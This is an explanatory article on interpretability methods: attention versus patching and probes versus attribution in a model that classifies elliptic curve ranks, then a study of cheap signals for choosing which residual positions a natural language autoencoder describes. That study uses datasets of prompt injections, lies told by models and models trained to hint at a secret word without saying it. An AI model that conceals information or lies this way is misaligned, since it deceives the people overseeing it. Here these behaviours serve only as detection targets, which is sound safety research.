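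### Elliptic curves: several methods in one small model

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, applied most of these methods to a model with only two layers. The model classifies elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve's rank measures how rich its set of rational solutions is, and every curve in the study had rank 0 or 1.

For most primes p, the number a_p is p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve in arithmetic modulo p. Numbers with composite indices follow from those with prime indices, so a₆ is a₂ times a₃. The model receives a₁ to a₁₂₈ as a sequence, so each position corresponds to one whole number. Its answer comes from a special classification token. Konda trained 50 models with different random seeds, and they classified about 99% of the curves correctly.

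Number theorists already had a way to estimate the rank from the same data, the Mestre–Nagao sum:

S = (1 / ln B) × Σ a_p × (ln p) / p, over primes p below B that don't divide the curve's conductor,

where the conductor is a whole number that records the primes at which the curve behaves irregularly. For large B, the sum should be near 1/2 for rank 0 and −1/2 for rank 1. In one representative model, Konda found a neuron whose input weights closely matched those in this formula, with a correlation of 0.952.

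Attention and patching disagreed about which primes matter most in that model. The attention figures below are the shares of attention that one first-layer head gives to each position from the classification token. For patching, Konda copied the residual vector at one position from the run for a rank-0 curve into the run for a rank-1 curve and averaged the recovery over 200 pairs.

| Position | Attention | Recovery | Place by recovery |
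|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Below 0.01 | 0.034 | 1 |
| 13 | 0.095 | 0.031 | 2 |
| 19 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.069 | 0.018 | 4 |
| 47 | Below 0.01 | 0.018 | 5 |
| 11 | 0.101 | Below 0.01 | Outside the top ten |

The two most attended primes are 11 and 13, yet patching ranks 31 first and leaves 11 out of the top ten. Both measurements can be right because they measure different things. The attention weight is position 11's share of one head's average, and it doesn't measure what the head copies or whether that affects the answer. Patching measures how much the answer changes when the vector at position 31 changes, regardless of which heads carry the information or whether it passes through another position first.

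The timing of the patch also matters. If Konda replaced the vectors after the first layer, that layer's heads had already copied the original information from position 11 to the classification token. The patch could then affect the answer only through the second layer, so the table would compare attention in one layer with effects through another.

The formula is another reason to be cautious about the patching ranks. Since |a_p| is at most 2√p, the largest possible term in the sum, before dividing by ln B, is 1.45 for 11 and 1.23 for 31. If the model computed this sum and each patch simply replaced one term, we would expect 11 to matter at least as much as 31. The recoveries are also small and close together, with the ten largest adding up to only 0.20, so their exact order could change with another 200 pairs or another model. The general preference for primes is much better established,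 because in all 50 models the first-layer heads together gave prime positions at least twice as much attention as composite ones.

Konda also compared a probe with direct attribution on the 512 neurons of the second layer's MLP. For the probe, Konda ordered the neurons by how well each one separates rank-0 curves from rank-1 curves, measured as the difference between its average activations on the two groups divided by the activations' typical spread. A linear probe on the top 20 neurons reached an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.992, which means a random rank-0 curve has a 99.2% chance of scoring higher than a random rank-1 curve.

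For direct attribution, Konda ranked the neurons by the size of w, the weight of each neuron's effect on the final logit difference. A curve's score is the sum of w × activation over the top neurons, using the model's own weights. With 20 neurons, this score reached an AUROC of 0.956.

According to the abstract, both figures come from the same neurons, but the method ranks the neurons separately for each figure. The ten neurons with the largest weights are all outside the top 100 for separating the ranks. A neuron with a weight of 0.9 and an activation of 2 for every curve adds 1.8 to every score, so it contributes a lot but doesn't help tell the curves apart. The top five neurons by weight gave an AUROC of about 0.50, and adding the sixth raised it to 0.883.

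Konda interprets the gap between 0.992 and 0.956 as a weakness in how the model reads out its information. The gap doesn't show this, because the two figures come from different neurons and different weights. With all 512 neurons, the full model has an AUROC of at least 0.999. It also makes good use of the probe's 20 neurons, whose average total contribution towards rank 0 is 9.71 for rank-0 curves and 1.19 for rank-1 curves. A fair test of the readout would apply both the probe's weights and the model's weights to the same 20 neurons.

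### Can cheap signals choose the positions?

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether measurements that need little compute can find positions worth decoding with a method that needs much more. A natural language autoencoder trains one model to describe a residual vector in a short paragraph and another to reconstruct the vector from that paragraph. Each description takes about 130 tokens to write, so describing every position in a long text is slow.

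The comparison covered thirteen signals. Four measure the model's next-token prediction, such as its uncertainty. Four measure attention, such as how much of it goes to the first few tokens. The other five measure the residual vector's size, its dependence on a few large coordinates, or its distance from the vector at the previous position.

The texts came from four datasets. Two contain prompt injections, one contains lies told by the model, and one comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Torrielli and colleagues generated a description of every position, 4.7 million in total, from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, classified each description, without other context, by whether it concerned the threat, such as the injected instruction or the secret word. Torrielli and colleagues then measured how well each signal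 ranked the positions with relevant descriptions above the rest.

Signals from the residual vector performed best in 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and model, and attention signals performed best in the other three. But most signals were weak, with a median AUROC of 0.584 after reversing any signal that scored below 0.5.

Researchers could not use one rule in all cases for whether higher or lower values of a signal indicate relevant positions. In this table, an AUROC below 0.5 means that lower values do.

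| Signal | Injection, Qwen 7B | Injection, Gemma 12B | Secret word, Qwen 7B | Secret word, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.372 | 0.397 | 0.566 | 0.522 |
| Length of the vector | 0.359 | 0.603 | 0.381 | 0.690 |
| Share of squared length in a few dominant coordinates | 0.261 | 0.412 | 0.796 | 0.703 |
| Chat structure alone | 0.786 | 0.759 | 0.850 | 0.904 |

Torrielli and colleagues explain that the uncertainty signal reverses direction between the datasets because an injected instruction is fluent text that a model can easily predict, whereas a model withholding a word is uncertain at the point where the word would go. The vector-length signal changes direction even between two models on the same dataset. A signal used in the wrong direction selects worse positions than random choice.

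The last row shows a logistic regression that uses only facts about the text, not activations. These facts include a token's position and whether it belongs to the user's message or the chat template. The regression did better than the best single signal in 12 of the 14 combinations, but it also made more use of the labels than the single signals, which used them only to set their direction. A similar regression that used only position in the text did much worse, so the chat structure matters.

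Describing only the 5% of positions that this regression ranked highest found at least one relevant description nearly as often as describing all of them. Its success rate, relative to describing all positions, was 99.5% on one injection dataset and 95.8% on the secret words, compared with 76.1% and 59.4% for random positions. The regression's rate fell to 81.3% on the lies. On the other injection dataset, random choice also reached 100%, because most positions there had relevant descriptions.

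The researchers had chosen one attention signal in advance, after a pilot experiment. For lies told by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the signal's AUROC was 0.717 over all positions but only 0.510 within individual conversations. It mostly distinguished parts of the chat format from each other, which is little help in choosing positions within one conversation. A signal with a good AUROC can also rank an irrelevant position first. In seven of the ten combinations where relevant positions were rare, the best signal's top-ranked position was never relevant, often because it was an attention sink.

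These labels measure whether a description mentions the threat, not whether the model uses the information at that position, and no person checked them. The secret-word models provide a good check that the descriptions depend on the vectors. With the same prompt, the descriptions included the model's own secret word at 12–25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

### A working order

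These results suggest starting with cheap maps and using them to decide where to intervene. Patching every site of a large model separately can take tens of thousands of runs. A gradient gives an estimate for all the sites from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

estimated change in logit difference = gradient at the site · (donor vector − recipient vector).

In the four-position example, the gradient at position 2 is (0, 0, 2) and the vectors differ by (0, 0, 4), so the estimate is 8 out of a gap of 9. At position 3 the gradient is the same but the difference is (0, 6, 0), so the estimate is 0. Both estimates are exact because the later layers are linear. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) found in *Transformer Field Theory* that such estimates also predict the effects of patches in models like GPT-2, as long as the changes are small enough for the response to stay roughly linear.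 The logit lens also maps what is readable, and direct logit attribution maps which positions contribute directly.

Researchers should next run each map on its matched controls, such as prompts with the same format but a different task or, for a probe, an untrained copy of the model. They should keep a separate set of prompts for the final tests.

Researchers can then write down the effect they expect from patching each candidate, and include some sites where they expect no effect. The start token is a poor choice of no-effect site because its vector is the same in both runs. Position 3 in the example is much better because its vectors differ and both the logit lens and the probe rank it first, so predicting zero recovery there tests the explanation. The tests should include both directions of patching and combinations of sites.

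The report should then claim only what each result supports:

| Result on new prompts | What researchers can claim |
|---|---|
| A long vector or many peaks | Nothing about the task without another test |
| A probe does better than its controls | The information is present in a form this probe can decode |
| The logit lens ranks the right answer highly | The answer is readable at this site |
| Patching the site changes the answer as predicted | The model uses something there that differs between the prompts |
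| Patching the site has no effect | Changing this site alone isn't enough in these prompts |
| Patching one direction works, and control searches fail | Changing this direction is enough to change the answer |

It should also include the number of sites searched, the number of independent prompts, the variation between repeated runs and the predictions that failed.
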